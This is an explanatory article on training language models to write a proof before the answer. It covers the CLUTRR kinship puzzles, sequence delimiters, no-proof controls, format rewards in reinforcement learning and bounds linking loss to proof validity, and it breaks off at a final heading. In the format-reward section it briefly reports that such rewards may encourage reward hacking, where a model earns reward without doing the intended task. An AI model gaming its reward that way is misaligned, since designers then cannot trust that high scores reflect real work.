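# Training language models to write a proof before the answer: the sequence format, the objective and what the proofs guarantee

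## The model, the task and what counts as a proof

Researchers can get step-by-step derivations from a language model by training it to write a proof before its answer. They take problems for which they already have a derivation and an answer, write each one out in the order problem, proof, answer, and train the model to predict every next word. Given only a new problem, the trained model continues the text with a proof and then an answer. Other studies call the proof a trace, a rationale or a chain of thought.

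Gontier, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Systematic Generalization in Neural Proof Generation with Transformers*, tried this on puzzles about family relations. They wrote that they "turn language models into approximate proof generators". The generators are approximate in that they imitate the proofs in their training data, and the method doesn't guarantee that any particular proof is correct. Family puzzles suit this work because they have few, fixed rules, so a short program can check every line the model writes.

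### How a language model produces text

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. For any stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to each word that could follow. In one of their examples, the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for". The units are actually tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common English word is usually one token, while a long German noun may take three.

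To generate text, a program repeats this prediction. It gives the model a prompt, which is the user's text, and the model returns probabilities for the next token. The program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. In the example, once "all" has been added, the most likely next token is "the", with probability 0.77. The model's own output becomes context for later predictions in the same way as the prompt, so when the model reaches the answer, its context includes the proof it has just written and any mistakes in it.

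Prompting works for the same reason. If a prompt ends with a question followed by "A:", the most likely continuation is an answer, because answers follow questions in this format throughout the training text. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the question is who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The model assigns a high probability to "Charles" and then, once "Charles" has been added to the text, to "Darwin".

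Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017 for machine translation. A neural network multiplies and adds long lists of numbers, using adjustable values called parameters. Training changes the parameters so that the tokens that come next in the training text receive higher probabilities. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, and each layer updates that list with information from other tokens. In a decoder-only transformer, each position uses information only from earlier positions, so the model cannot look ahead at the token it has to predict.

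The alternative is an encoder–decoder model, in which one part processes the source text and another generates the output. Lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) give translation as the typical use, since the input and output may not share a set of tokens. A decoder-only model handles the problem, proof and answer as one sequence, so whoever prepares the training data has to mark where each part begins.

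### The family puzzles

The puzzles come from *CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark, or standard set of test problems, designed to test reasoning from text. Each problem has a story, which states some relations within a family, and a query about two people whose relation the story doesn't state.

A program builds the problems. It first generates a random family with marriages and children, then applies a set of kinship rules repeatedly until it has derived every relation in that family. The result is a graph whose points are people and whose lines are the relations between them. The program then picks one relation as the target and works backwards. It replaces the target with two relations that together imply it, replaces one of those with two more, and continues until it has as many facts as the researcher wants. These facts become the story, the target becomes the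 answer, and the chain of replacements supplies a proof.

Every rule combines two relations into one: if r₁(x, z) and r₂(z, y), then r₃(x, y). For instance, a parent's parent is a grandparent, and a sibling's sibling is a sibling. The rules ignore gender, which the program fills in afterwards to choose between words such as "grandson" and "granddaughter". The appendix to the CLUTRR paper lists 16 rules, although McGill University's web page *Introducing CLUTRR* gives the number as 15. The rules cover 22 kinship words. The designers kept the set small to avoid ambiguous cases.

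One problem from Gontier and colleagues shows how the rules work. Natasha is Betty's granddaughter, Florence is Gregorio's sister, and Gregorio is Natasha's brother. Who is Florence for Betty? No sentence in the story mentions both women, so the solver has to connect them through Gregorio and Natasha:

1. Gregorio is Natasha's brother, and Natasha is Betty's granddaughter, so Gregorio is Betty's grandson.
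2. Florence is Gregorio's sister, and Gregorio is Betty's grandson, so Florence is Betty's granddaughter.

Both lines apply the rule that a grandchild's sibling is also a grandchild, and the words "brother" and "sister" settle the gender. The second line depends on the first because the fact that Gregorio is Betty's grandson isn't in the story. Another proof is equally good: Florence is Gregorio's sister and Gregorio is Natasha's brother, so Florence is Natasha's sister and therefore Betty's granddaughter.

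### Facts, steps, proofs and levels

A fact is a relation between two people, such as "Florence is the sister of Gregorio", and corresponds to the triple (Florence, sister, Gregorio). A proof step is one sentence that combines two known facts into a new one, as each numbered line above does. A proof is the complete sequence of steps that should lead from the story to the answer.

The level of a problem is the number of relations stated in its story. A level-k problem has k stated relations among k + 1 people and needs k − 1 proof steps, because each step combines two relations in the chain into one. Florence's problem has three relations, four people and two steps, so it is level 3. These counts assume that the story contains no irrelevant relations. CLUTRR can also add irrelevant relations, and the number of relations would then overstate the length of the proof.

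A proof is valid if every step follows by the kinship rules from facts that the story gives or the proof derives. If a model wrote only line 2 above, its conclusion would be right but the proof would be invalid, because neither the story nor any other step establishes that Gregorio is Betty's grandson. Answer accuracy is the share of problems whose final answer is correct, whether or not the proof is valid, so a model can do well on answer accuracy and badly on proof validity, or the reverse.

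The proofs of Gontier and colleagues are English sentences that follow a fixed pattern ("since … and …, then …"). The model can put any words into them, and a separate program judges the result only afterwards. "Proof" therefore means much less here than in formal mathematics, where proofs can be written in a formal language and a proof assistant such as Lean accepts them only if each inference follows from the axioms and definitions.

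A proof counts as valid if it follows CLUTRR's rules, but those rules don't always hold in real families. One rule treats any grandparent of a person's child as that person's own parent, when the grandparent could equally be a parent-in-law. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that they oversimplified kinship to keep the task manageable. This does little harm to a study of whether models can follow rules.

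### The data and the models

Gontier and colleagues generated 390,000 problems at levels 2 to 10. They trained their models on 300,000 problems at levels 2, 4 and 6, and tested them on 10,000 problems at each of the nine levels. Levels 3 and 5 test interpolation because they lie between trained levels. Levels 7 to 10 test extrapolation, meaning whether a model can handle longer chains than any in its training data.

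The main models were five-layer, decoder-only transformers, tiny even for 2020. They had about 2.5 million parameters and a vocabulary of 90 tokens for stories in templated English, and about 3.5 million parameters and 1,800 tokens for stories that people had written. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Jurafsky and Martin mention, has 405 billion parameters, more than a hundred thousand times as many. The main models started from scratch and were trained on no English beyond the puzzles. Side experiments used a 145-million-parameter version, an encoder–decoder, and GPT-2, which OpenAI had already trained on a large body of ordinary text.

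On CLUTRR's original test sets, Gontier and colleagues found accuracy of about 99% at the trained levels and about 0% at all others. They traced the gap to how the generator had assigned first names. All the names in the level-4 test problems, for example, occurred in the training data, but only about a fifth to a third of the names at the untrained levels did. The near-zero scores therefore don't show that the model was unable to handle new lengths, because most of the names were also new to it.

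They then built a second version in which every test name also occurred in training. This did not solve the problem either, because most of the facts were still new. With 272 names and 20 types of relation, there are about 1.5 million possible facts, and a training set of this size could include only a fraction of them. Answer accuracy stayed below a third at every level, including those used in training. The authors suspected that the models never learned to represent each of so many names well, and so had little chance of learning anything about how facts combine.

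They solved this by replacing the names in each story with tokens drawn at random from a set of 20, which is enough because every story has fewer than 20 people. That leaves 20 × 19 × 20 = 7,600 possible facts, and every fact in the test problems now appears in the training data. The table gives the percentage of test material that also appears in training, before and after this change.

| Test level | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
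|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real names: facts | 15 | 6 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 8 |
| Real names: proof steps | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Real names: whole proofs | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 tokens: facts | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 tokens: proof steps | 73 | 58 | 53 | 54 | 51 | 59 | 57 | 54 | 52 |
| 20 tokens: whole proofs | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

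With tokens, roughly half to three quarters of the proof steps are familiar from training, but no whole proof above level 2 is familiar. A model therefore cannot solve the longer problems by recalling a whole proof, though it may well recall some of the steps.

In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2020), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer asked why the model needs a proof if every fact has already appeared in training. Because the tokens are random, "Person 4 is the sister of person 9" can be true in one story and false in another, so a model that has seen the sentence many times still has to work out whether it holds in the current story. Another reviewer raised a more serious objection, calling the failure on new facts a major limitation. The main experiments avoid that failure by testing only whether a model can combine familiar facts in unfamiliar ways,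 which is a narrower ability than reasoning about people it has never met.

### Is this natural language?

The simpler version of the data, called the facts template, states each fact in one of five sentence patterns, such as "Florence is Gregorio's sister" or "Gregorio is a brother of Natasha". One reviewer objected that this is hardly language, because the model receives a list of triples and produces more triples, and the remaining words are "basically separators that are devoid of meaning". Another reviewer called the dataset "somewhat toy", with its 90 tokens and few relations.

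The other version of the data tests how much this matters. Sinha and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to turn sets of one, two or three facts into short stories. They collected 6,016 of these and joined them to make longer ones. In the crowd-written version of Florence's problem, Betty picks berries with her son's daughter Natasha, Gregorio takes his sister Florence to a baseball game, and a grandmother is coming to look after the children while their parents are away. A solver has to work out who "their grandmother" is and ignore the baseball game. Crowd workers with a time limit solved 77% of the three-relation puzzles and 48% of the four-relation ones, while trained annotators with unlimited time solved them all.

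The small transformers did much worse on these stories than on the templated ones. Gontier and colleagues report that answer accuracy fell steadily as the level rose, that the models failed to generalise even to the levels between the trained ones, and that most of the proofs they wrote were invalid. They attribute this to the models having to extract the relations from noisy text before they can start any inference.

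Earlier evidence from Sinha and colleagues fits that explanation. Their text-based models, which chose an answer without writing a proof, did much worse than a network that received the family graph directly. The text-based models became competitive when the test stories reused the wordings of the training stories, so unfamiliar wording had held them back more than the logic had.

The objection is largely right about the name but less damaging to the experiment. In slides for a talk about the paper, Gontier and colleagues call the templated stories "synthetic language" and reserve "natural language" for the crowd-written ones. The reviewers, as summarized in NeurIPS's meta-review (2020), similarly found the link to natural language potentially a bit misleading but the main claims sound and significant. Plain templates are even an advantage for testing whether a model can chain relations into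 a proof, since a wrong step is much less likely to come from misreading the story.

It is unclear how far the findings carry over to ordinary English. Gontier's doctoral thesis, Angelard-Gontier (2023), *Natural Language Reasoning with Transformer Language Models*, reports that models pretrained on general text reasoned better, although they had not been explicitly trained for reasoning tasks. It also describes a follow-up in which labelling each entity's type improved performance by up to 20% on tasks that require symbolic reasoning, but helped less on tasks closer to natural language. The crowd workers' prose appears only in the stories. Queries, proofs and answers follow templates in both versions of the data, so even the models trained on the crowd workers' stories learned to write proofs in "since … then" sentences.

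## Writing the training sequence and its delimiters

A training example is a single string that holds the story, the question, the proof and the answer, in that order. At the head of each part stands a delimiter token, a marker that separates the parts of the sequence. Gontier and colleagues use four: STORY, QUERY, PROOF and ANSWER. Written out for training, Florence's problem looks like this:

> STORY Gregorio is a brother of Natasha. Natasha is a granddaughter to Betty. Florence is Gregorio's sister.
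>
> QUERY Who is Florence for Betty?
>
> PROOF since Gregorio is the brother of Natasha, and Natasha is a granddaughter of Betty, then Gregorio is a grandson to Betty. since Florence is the sister of Gregorio, and Gregorio is a grandson of Betty, then Florence is the granddaughter of Betty.
>
> ANSWER Florence is the granddaughter of Betty.

The line breaks are only for legibility, and the model receives one unbroken sequence. In the actual data, each delimiter is in angle brackets, and in the main experiments, random person tokens replace the names.

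A decoder-only model cannot look ahead, so the proof has to come before the answer. A proof placed after the answer could only justify what the model had already given. The steps above run from the story's facts to the answer. Gontier and colleagues also trained models on the same steps in reverse order, with the same four delimiters.

### Two prompts for one model

To test a trained model, the researcher cuts the string off after a delimiter and lets the model continue. Gontier and colleagues cut it in two places. The first prompt ends at PROOF:

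> STORY … QUERY Who is Florence for Betty? PROOF

The model then has to write the steps, the ANSWER token and the answer. The other prompt includes a correct proof and ends at ANSWER:

> STORY … QUERY Who is Florence for Betty? PROOF since Gregorio is the brother of Natasha … ANSWER

The model now has to write only the answer. The same trained model can handle both prompts because each begins a string like those in its training data. Comparing its accuracy on the two prompts separates its ability to write a proof from its ability to use one.

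A supplied proof can also come from another model. In *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?*, Schuff, Yang and colleagues (2021) had several models decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Each model produced a label and an explanation, and the majority label won. In one version, the researchers gave each explanation to a GPT-2 model that they had trained to write the explanation before the label, and had it predict only the label. A model's vote counted only if GPT-2 predicted the same label. Accuracy was 90.24% both with and without this filter.

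### What the delimiters do

A delimiter marks which part of the sequence the text after it belongs to. The sentence "Gregorio is a grandson of Betty" could be a given fact in a story or a conclusion in a proof, and the nearest delimiter before it shows which.

During generation, ending the prompt with the same PROOF token makes a proof step the most likely continuation, much as ending an ordinary prompt with "A:" makes an answer the most likely continuation.

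ANSWER also ends the proof. When the prompt stops at PROOF, the model sets the number of steps itself by emitting ANSWER, and it learns where to put this token from the training strings. At levels 2, 4 and 6, the shortest proofs have one, three and five steps. At any other level, the model has to emit ANSWER after a number of steps that no short training proof has.

The delimiters let a program split the output for scoring. Gontier and colleagues define the proof as all sentences between PROOF and ANSWER, and the answer as the first sentence after ANSWER. Their program matches each sentence against the templates to recover the people and the relation, then checks the proof and the answer separately.

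### A control without a proof

To find out whether writing proofs helps, researchers need a comparison model that answers directly. The simplest way to train one would be to delete the proof and its delimiter, but then the two models would receive different prompts. Gontier and colleagues instead keep the delimiter and put a dummy in place of the proof:

> STORY … QUERY Who is Florence for Betty? PROOF none. ANSWER Florence is the granddaughter of Betty.

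This no-proof control gets the same prompt as the other models, ending at PROOF. It writes "none", then ANSWER, then the answer, and the same program scores it.

The control keeps the same format but not the same length. One proof step in the example has 21 words, so a five-step proof puts about a hundred words between the question and the answer, while the control puts only one word there. The control therefore generates far fewer tokens before it answers, and its answer comes earlier in the sequence. Either difference could affect accuracy, regardless of what the proof contains.

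*Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (Valle and Reid, 2026) deals with both problems in a study of models with about a million parameters. The puzzles consist of nested brackets, and a trace deletes brackets until only the answer remains. The direct-answer models get neither the trace nor its delimiters. To keep positions from distorting the comparison, Valle and Reid trained all models with artificial gaps in the position numbering, so that even short examples covered a wide range of positions. They also built a control with dots in place of the trace's content to test whether extra tokens alone are enough.

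The dots lowered accuracy on one task. When randomly chosen difficulty levels were held out of training, the models correctly answered 95% of the held-out problems with real traces, 94% with no trace and only 10% with dots. A dummy proof can evidently do harm, so a researcher who finds that proofs beat a dummy still needs to compare them with direct answering.

### Choosing and encoding the markers

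A delimiter can be ordinary text, such as "Answer:", or a new token added to the model's vocabulary. Ordinary text is easier to use with an existing model, which already has a representation of the words, but it can be ambiguous. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), on a family of models from Alibaba, discusses an early chat format that put "human:" or "assistant:" before each turn of a conversation. Since these are common words, a model may have trouble telling the marker from the same word elsewhere. Qwen instead uses special tokens that don't appear in the pretraining text.

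*Think in Sentences* (Liu, Li and Xu, 2026) tested how much the choice of delimiter matters. The researchers put a delimiter after every sentence in the worked examples of a prompt, and the models then used it in their own output. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2 from 73.9% to 81.7%, while the much larger DeepSeek-V3 gained only 0.3 points. When the researchers varied the delimiter, only those easily distinguished from ordinary text, such as a row of hash signs or the word "and" in angle brackets, beat the undelimited prompt on all the tasks in the comparison. The bare words "and" and "seg" often did worse. These delimiters separate sentences rather than a proof from an answer, but in both cases a model can confuse a marker with content.

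A token added to a pretrained model needs training before it is useful, because its embedding (the list of numbers that represents it) and the output weights that predict it contain nothing learned in pretraining. Liu and colleagues therefore added their delimiter to the vocabulary only in a separate experiment, in which they fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on text with delimiters at every sentence boundary. This was less of a concern for Gontier and colleagues because they trained their main models from scratch. Every word began equally untrained, and one pass through the data contains each delimiter 300,000 times.

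The sequence also needs an end marker. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a base model continues until it emits an end-of-sequence token or fills its context window, the longest stretch of text it can handle. If no end marker follows the answer in training, the model doesn't learn to stop there and may go on to write another story. The string that Gontier and colleagues print has no such marker, but they score only the first sentence after ANSWER, so further text doesn't affect the score. Schuff and colleagues, and Valle and Reid, put an end marker after the answer.

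Training and prompting have to split the text into tokens in the same way. Many tokenisers attach a space to the word after it, so a stray space at the end of a prompt can create a token sequence that never occurred in training. A tokeniser might also merge the digits of a number such as "29" into one token, and the model then couldn't directly read off the digits it has to add. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) taught models to write out long addition with spaces between the digits ("2 9 + 5 7") so that each digit became its own token.

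The developers of deployed models give similar advice. Google's report on its open model family, *Gemma* (2024), warns that prompts without the training format will very likely produce worse text, though it can still be coherent. OpenAI (2025) says in its guide to harmony, the format of its gpt-oss models, that the models "will not work correctly" without it. The company supplies a library that turns a conversation into the right tokens and splits the model's output back into its parts, so developers don't have to assemble the string by hand.

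### How the format fails

Sometimes the model never writes ANSWER. It may stop after the last proof step, which can already state the correct relation. The scoring program then finds no sentence after ANSWER and marks the answer wrong, so answer accuracy understates how often the model worked out the correct relation. If the marker that closes the trace is missing, Valle and Reid treat everything after the question as the answer. This works when the model skips the trace and answers directly, but not when it writes a trace and forgets to close it, because the trace then counts as part of the answer.

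The model may also never finish a proof, repeating steps or deriving irrelevant facts until it reaches the length limit. The ANSWER token is missing here too, but the output is exactly as long as the limit allows, which distinguishes the two cases. A limit can also cut off a good proof. The Python models of Nye and colleagues could generate at most 512 tokens, and the correct traces fit within that limit for only 212 of the 500 programming tasks in their test set. They reported results on those 212, which keeps the length limit from distorting the scores but leaves out the tasks with the longest traces.

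Text that doesn't parse is harder to judge. Gontier and colleagues count a whole proof as invalid if their program can't extract the facts from every sentence, so a garbled word can invalidate a proof just as a false inference does. Nye and colleagues met an extreme case when they gave a model three worked examples and had it trace short Python programs. Their scoring program looked for the final value under the name "output", but the model kept the variable name from inside the function, "v0". Accuracy was roughly zero under the planned scoring and 26.5% once the researchers accepted the other name, against 11% for direct prediction. The correction is reasonable because the model had computed those values correctly, but the case shows why researchers should check the raw outputs before drawing conclusions about reasoning from a score near zero.

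The last failure comes from a delimiter that also occurs in the data. Suppose the marker is the ordinary word "answer" and a crowd worker wrote that Betty didn't answer the phone. A program that cuts at the first "answer" would split the story there, and the model would learn that an answer can begin in the middle of a sentence. The symptoms are proofs that break off early and answers that start with fragments of prose. Researchers can search the stories, questions and proofs for the marker before training, and count how often it appears in each output afterwards.

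### From rationales to thinking tags

The idea of writing the derivation first is older than GPT-2. Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017), in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, collected about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems with written solutions, which they called rationales. The target text for each problem was the rationale, followed by an end-of-rationale symbol, the letter of the correct option and an end-of-sentence symbol. Unlike a plain language model, their model generated small programs that did the arithmetic and wrote the text. The search for these programs failed without the rationales.

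By 2021, an ordinary pretrained model could be trained on the whole sequence. Schuff and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on strings that marked the explanation and the label separately, once with the explanation first and once with the label first. In the same year, Nye and colleagues introduced what they called a scratchpad, which puts intermediate results between a pair of "scratch" tags and the final result after the closing tag. To add 29 and 57, the model writes each column and its carry inside the tags, then 86 after them. The family puzzles use the same format with different marker names.

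In all these cases, the training data included the text between the markers. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), however, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning without worked examples. Each prompt contained a short instruction to put the reasoning between "think" tags and the answer between "answer" tags, followed by the question. The model generated 16 outputs per question, a program scored them, and training made outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely.

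The developers first limited each output to 32,768 tokens. When they doubled the limit after about 8,200 training steps, both the length of the outputs and the model's performance jumped. The old limit had probably been cutting off some useful reasoning.

### Rewarding the format

If no examples demonstrate the format, something else has to enforce it. DeepSeek's score for R1-Zero was the sum of two equally weighted parts, an accuracy reward for a correct answer and a format reward for putting the reasoning inside the designated tags. The developers wanted to see what the model would develop by itself, so they put no condition on the content of the reasoning, and nonsense inside the tags would still earn the full format reward.

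Later projects weight the format differently. *DeepResearcher* (2025), on training models to search the web, gives −1 to any output with missing or broken tags. All other outputs score between 0 and 1, based on the words their answer shares with the reference answer. A correct answer in broken tags therefore scores below a wrong one in intact tags. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), on agents that write research reports, is more lenient. Its format reward gives 0.5 for proper answer tags, 0.2 for citations, 0.2 for reasoning blocks and 0.1 for using a tool, so an output with no reasoning can still score 0.8.

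*Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) has the most detailed scheme, in which an output has three parts and six tags. The output gains half a point for each tag that occurs exactly once and loses half a point for each tag that doesn't. It gains further points for the right order and for beginning and ending with the right tags. Counting each tag catches missing delimiters and extra ones in the text, the same faults that interfere with scoring in the family puzzles.

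It is less clear whether a separate format reward is necessary. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) cites evidence that models trained only for accuracy learn the format quickly if the prompt describes it well. It also cites work in which format rewards may have encouraged reward hacking, where a model earns the reward without doing what its designers wanted. This risk is plausible because a format reward makes outputs easy to split into their parts but doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning.

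### The format in 2026

Many current models can answer with or without visible reasoning, which their developers call thinking, and delimiters often control the switch. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes how this works in Qwen3. With thinking on, the model writes its reasoning inside a think block before it responds. With thinking off, the software puts an empty think block into the prompt, and the model responds directly. The developers fine-tuned the largest Qwen3 models on a mixture of examples with and without thinking, and the smaller models learned both modes from the larger ones. The empty block does the same job as "none" after PROOF, except that one model handles both modes and the user chooses between them.

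DeepSeek has shortened the signal further. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reproduces a prompt for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with thinking turned off. In that prompt, a closing think tag with no opening tag directly follows the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model starts at a point where the reasoning is already over.

DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes three modes: no thinking, high effort and maximum effort. The think tokens distinguish the response formats and mark where the reasoning goes, but they don't determine its length. To control length, the developers used different length penalties and context windows in reinforcement learning. In the maximum mode, the software also begins the prompt with an instruction to be thorough and write out every intermediate step.

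OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a format that uses channels instead of tags. Every message from the model begins with the name of a channel: "analysis" for reasoning, "commentary" for calls to outside tools, or "final" for the answer that the user sees. The prompt ends where the model's turn begins, and the model picks the channel, so it writes the delimiters at both the start and the end of its reasoning, whereas Gontier and colleagues supplied the opening delimiter, PROOF. Channels also have more uses than a single delimiter between proof and answer. The model can reason, call a tool, read the result and reason again before it answers, and developers can remove the reasoning of earlier turns from a long conversation, as OpenAI tells them to.

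Language models now often reason before answering by default. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that, among the models tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro have thinking switched on unless the user changes it, and GLM-5.3 always has it on.

Researchers know less about what the delimiters do inside a model. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found that models assign systematically higher log-probabilities, by 3% to 20%, to tokens after the closing think tag than to those before it. The paper interprets the thinking part as a demanding search and the answer part as the easy output of a decision already made. That may be right, but an answer that largely repeats a conclusion from the reasoning would be easier to predict even without a tag between them.

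Liu and colleagues studied the delimiter more directly, using attention maps, which show how strongly each position in the text draws on the others. They concluded that their delimiters capture more information than normal tokens, which would mean that the model also uses a delimiter to gather up what it has just read. Their fine-tuning results are compatible with this. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, a model trained with sentence delimiters scored 62.8%, against 56.7% for one trained on the same text without them. But attention maps only show where information could flow, and nobody in these studies removed the information at the delimiter to see whether the answers changed.

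## The training objective and why the result is only approximate

Whatever markers a training sequence contains, the model learns from it by predicting one token after another. Gontier and colleagues write the objective as

> L(θ) = Σᵢ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁; θ)

where wᵢ is the i-th token and θ stands for the model's parameters. Training looks for the parameters that make this sum as large as possible. In practice, programs minimise its negative, the loss, which amounts to the same thing. With natural logarithms, the unit of loss is the nat. A token costs 0.01 nats if the model gave it a probability of 0.99, 0.69 nats at a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 nats at 0.01.

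### Splitting the sum at the delimiters

Let x be the problem (story and query), y the proof and a the answer. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so its logarithm splits into a sum:

> log P(x, y, a) = log P(x) + log P(y | x) + log P(a | x, y)

Raising log P(y | x) teaches the model to write a proof for a given problem, and raising log P(a | x, y) teaches it to write the answer given the problem and the proof. The same network computes both terms, so the method needs no separate reasoning module. Gontier and colleagues contrast this with earlier neural theorem provers, which tend to combine a network with a symbolic component and assume a predefined set of rules.

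The drawback is that the objective has no term for validity. The loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to each next token in the training sequence. If that sequence continues with "the grandson of", probability assigned to "a grandson of", which would be equally true, raises the loss as much as the same probability assigned to "the uncle of", which would be false.

The factorisation also shows what the model's answer depends on. To get the probability of an answer given only the problem, one has to add up the contributions of all the proofs that the model might write:

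> P(a | x) = Σ P(y | x) · P(a | x, y), summed over every possible y

Suppose that for Florence's problem, the model writes the proof through Betty's grandson Gregorio with probability 0.6, the one through Florence's sister Natasha with probability 0.3, and a faulty proof with probability 0.1. It then answers "granddaughter" with probability 0.99 after either good proof and 0.4 after a faulty one. The total probability of answering "granddaughter" is 0.594 + 0.297 + 0.04, or about 0.93. A single run samples one proof and then an answer that depends on it, so one user may get a faulty proof while the next gets a good one.

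Nobody can compute the full sum, because a two-step proof is 42 tokens long and a vocabulary of 90 tokens allows about 10⁸² strings of that length. Researchers can estimate the sum by generating many outputs and counting how often each answer appears. Training raises only one term of the sum, the one for the proof in the dataset.

### Fitting the distribution of training proofs

A dataset may contain more than one proof for the same kind of problem, in different orders or wordings. If two proofs are equally common, the best a model can do is give each a probability of one half, which results in a loss of 0.69 nats. The average loss therefore has a minimum above zero, set by how much the data vary. The amount by which a model's loss exceeds this minimum is called the excess loss. It equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data to the model, which measures how far the model's probability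 distribution is from the data's and is zero only when the two are identical.

A perfectly trained model would write each proof as often as it appears in the dataset. An "approximate proof generator" is a model that approximates this distribution of proofs, and its excess loss measures the gap between the model's distribution and the dataset's.

If every training proof is valid and every training answer correct, the excess loss also limits how often the model can go wrong. Let p be the distribution of training outputs (proof plus answer) for a problem, q the model's distribution, V the set of valid outputs with a correct answer, and e the excess loss in nats. Then

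> −e = Σ p log (q / p) ≤ log Σ p · (q / p) = log Σ q ≤ log q(V)

where the sums run over the outputs that the training data can contain. The first inequality holds because an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality). The last one holds because all the outputs in the sum belong to V. Taking exponentials gives

> q(V) ≥ exp(−e)

The same inequality extends the result from one problem to many. If e is the excess averaged over problems, the average share of valid outputs is at least exp(−e).

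A 60-token proof has about three steps in the kinship format. If we ignore the few tokens of the answer, an excess of 0.005 nats per token makes e 0.3, so at least 74% of the outputs are valid. With 0.05 nats per token, e is 3 and the guaranteed share falls to about 5%. The table gives this share for other lengths, assuming the training data include proofs of that length.

| Excess loss per token | 20 tokens (about one step) | 60 tokens (about three steps) | 180 tokens (about nine steps) |
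|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 nats | 98% | 94% | 84% |
| 0.005 nats | 90% | 74% | 41% |
| 0.05 nats | 37% | 5% | 0.01% |

No better formula is possible without more information. A model meets this one exactly if it spreads a share exp(−e) of its probability over the valid proofs in the right proportions and puts the rest on invalid ones. Most models will do better, because part of the excess comes from harmless differences. Suppose the training proofs use "the brother of" and "a brother of" equally often, and the model writes "the" nine times in ten. This difference adds 0.51 nats to the excess each time the choice comes up. One such choice lowers the guarantee to 60%, even if the model never makes a logical mistake.

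To use the formula, a researcher must measure the loss on new problems, because a model can reach a low loss on its training set by memorising it. The researcher must also know the minimum loss, which is possible for the family puzzles, because a program with known random choices generates them, but not for proofs that people wrote.

The guarantee also holds only for problems from the training distribution, so a low loss on levels 2, 4 and 6 implies nothing about levels 3 or 10. The models of Gontier and colleagues seldom wrote valid proofs at levels they were not trained on.

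The formula also assumes that the program samples tokens according to the model's probabilities. Many programs instead use greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. This often helps, but it can also make the results worse. Suppose that a problem has three equally common valid proofs, each beginning with a different word, and that the model assigns a probability of 20% to each of them and 40% to a single invalid proof. The excess loss is 0.51 nats, and sampling produces a valid proof 60% of the time, exactly as the formula guarantees, but greedy decoding always produces the invalid one.

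Faulty training data also break the guarantee. If 2% of the training proofs are invalid, a model with no excess loss has learned that distribution exactly, so 2% of the proofs it writes are invalid.

### How small errors multiply

The table's values fall steeply from left to right because a proof is valid only if all its steps are. If each step is correct with probability p, independently of the others, a proof of k steps is valid with probability pᵏ. At 95% per step, the proof is valid 77% of the time for a level-6 problem with five steps and 63% of the time for a level-10 problem with nine steps. To reach 90% at level 10, the model would need about 98.8% per step.

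Zhou and Li (2026), in *SCOPE*, studied this effect on induction identities, polynomial inequalities and divisibility claims in the proof assistant Lean, where a single wrong number usually makes the whole proof fail. They trained a model with 135 million parameters to write complete proofs. It got 96.37% of the tokens right on 48 held-out examples, but Lean accepted none of its proofs on a test suite of 218 problems.

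The model chose the whole sequence of operations correctly in 117 of the 218 cases. Zhou and Li attribute the failures to the integers in the text. On a separate control set of 20 problems, the model reproduced each integer correctly about 79% of the time, and a proof contained about 14.9 integers on average. Since 0.79 to the power of 14.9 is about 0.03, the predicted pass rate is 3%, or 0.6 proofs out of 20. One proof passed, which is compatible with the prediction but can't confirm it, and Zhou and Li call this a spot check.

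In their main test of the formula, which involved no model, the researchers took 2,617 correct proofs, replaced each integer with a wrong one at a chosen rate, and ran the results through Lean. About 56% of the proofs passed, against a prediction of 53%. The surplus came from integers that can change without affecting the argument, such as a positive multiplier, so the exponent should count only the elements on which the proof depends. The experiment shows that a proof needs nearly all its integers to be correct, but it doesn't show that a model's errors are independent, because the researchers made the errors independent by design. A model that misreads the story may get several steps wrong together. For the same average accuracy per step, clustering errors this way leaves more proofs entirely correct than pᵏ predicts.

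Another of their results suggests that proofs failed because of the model's wording as well as its integers. In one version, a symbolic engine (a program that does exact arithmetic) filled in the integers while the model still wrote the surrounding text, and only one of the 218 proofs passed.

When the model only chose the operations and a compiler wrote the whole text using the engine's numbers, Lean accepted 117 of the 218 proofs. Showing the model the engine's current result before each choice raised this to 191.

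### Training on correct text, generating from its own

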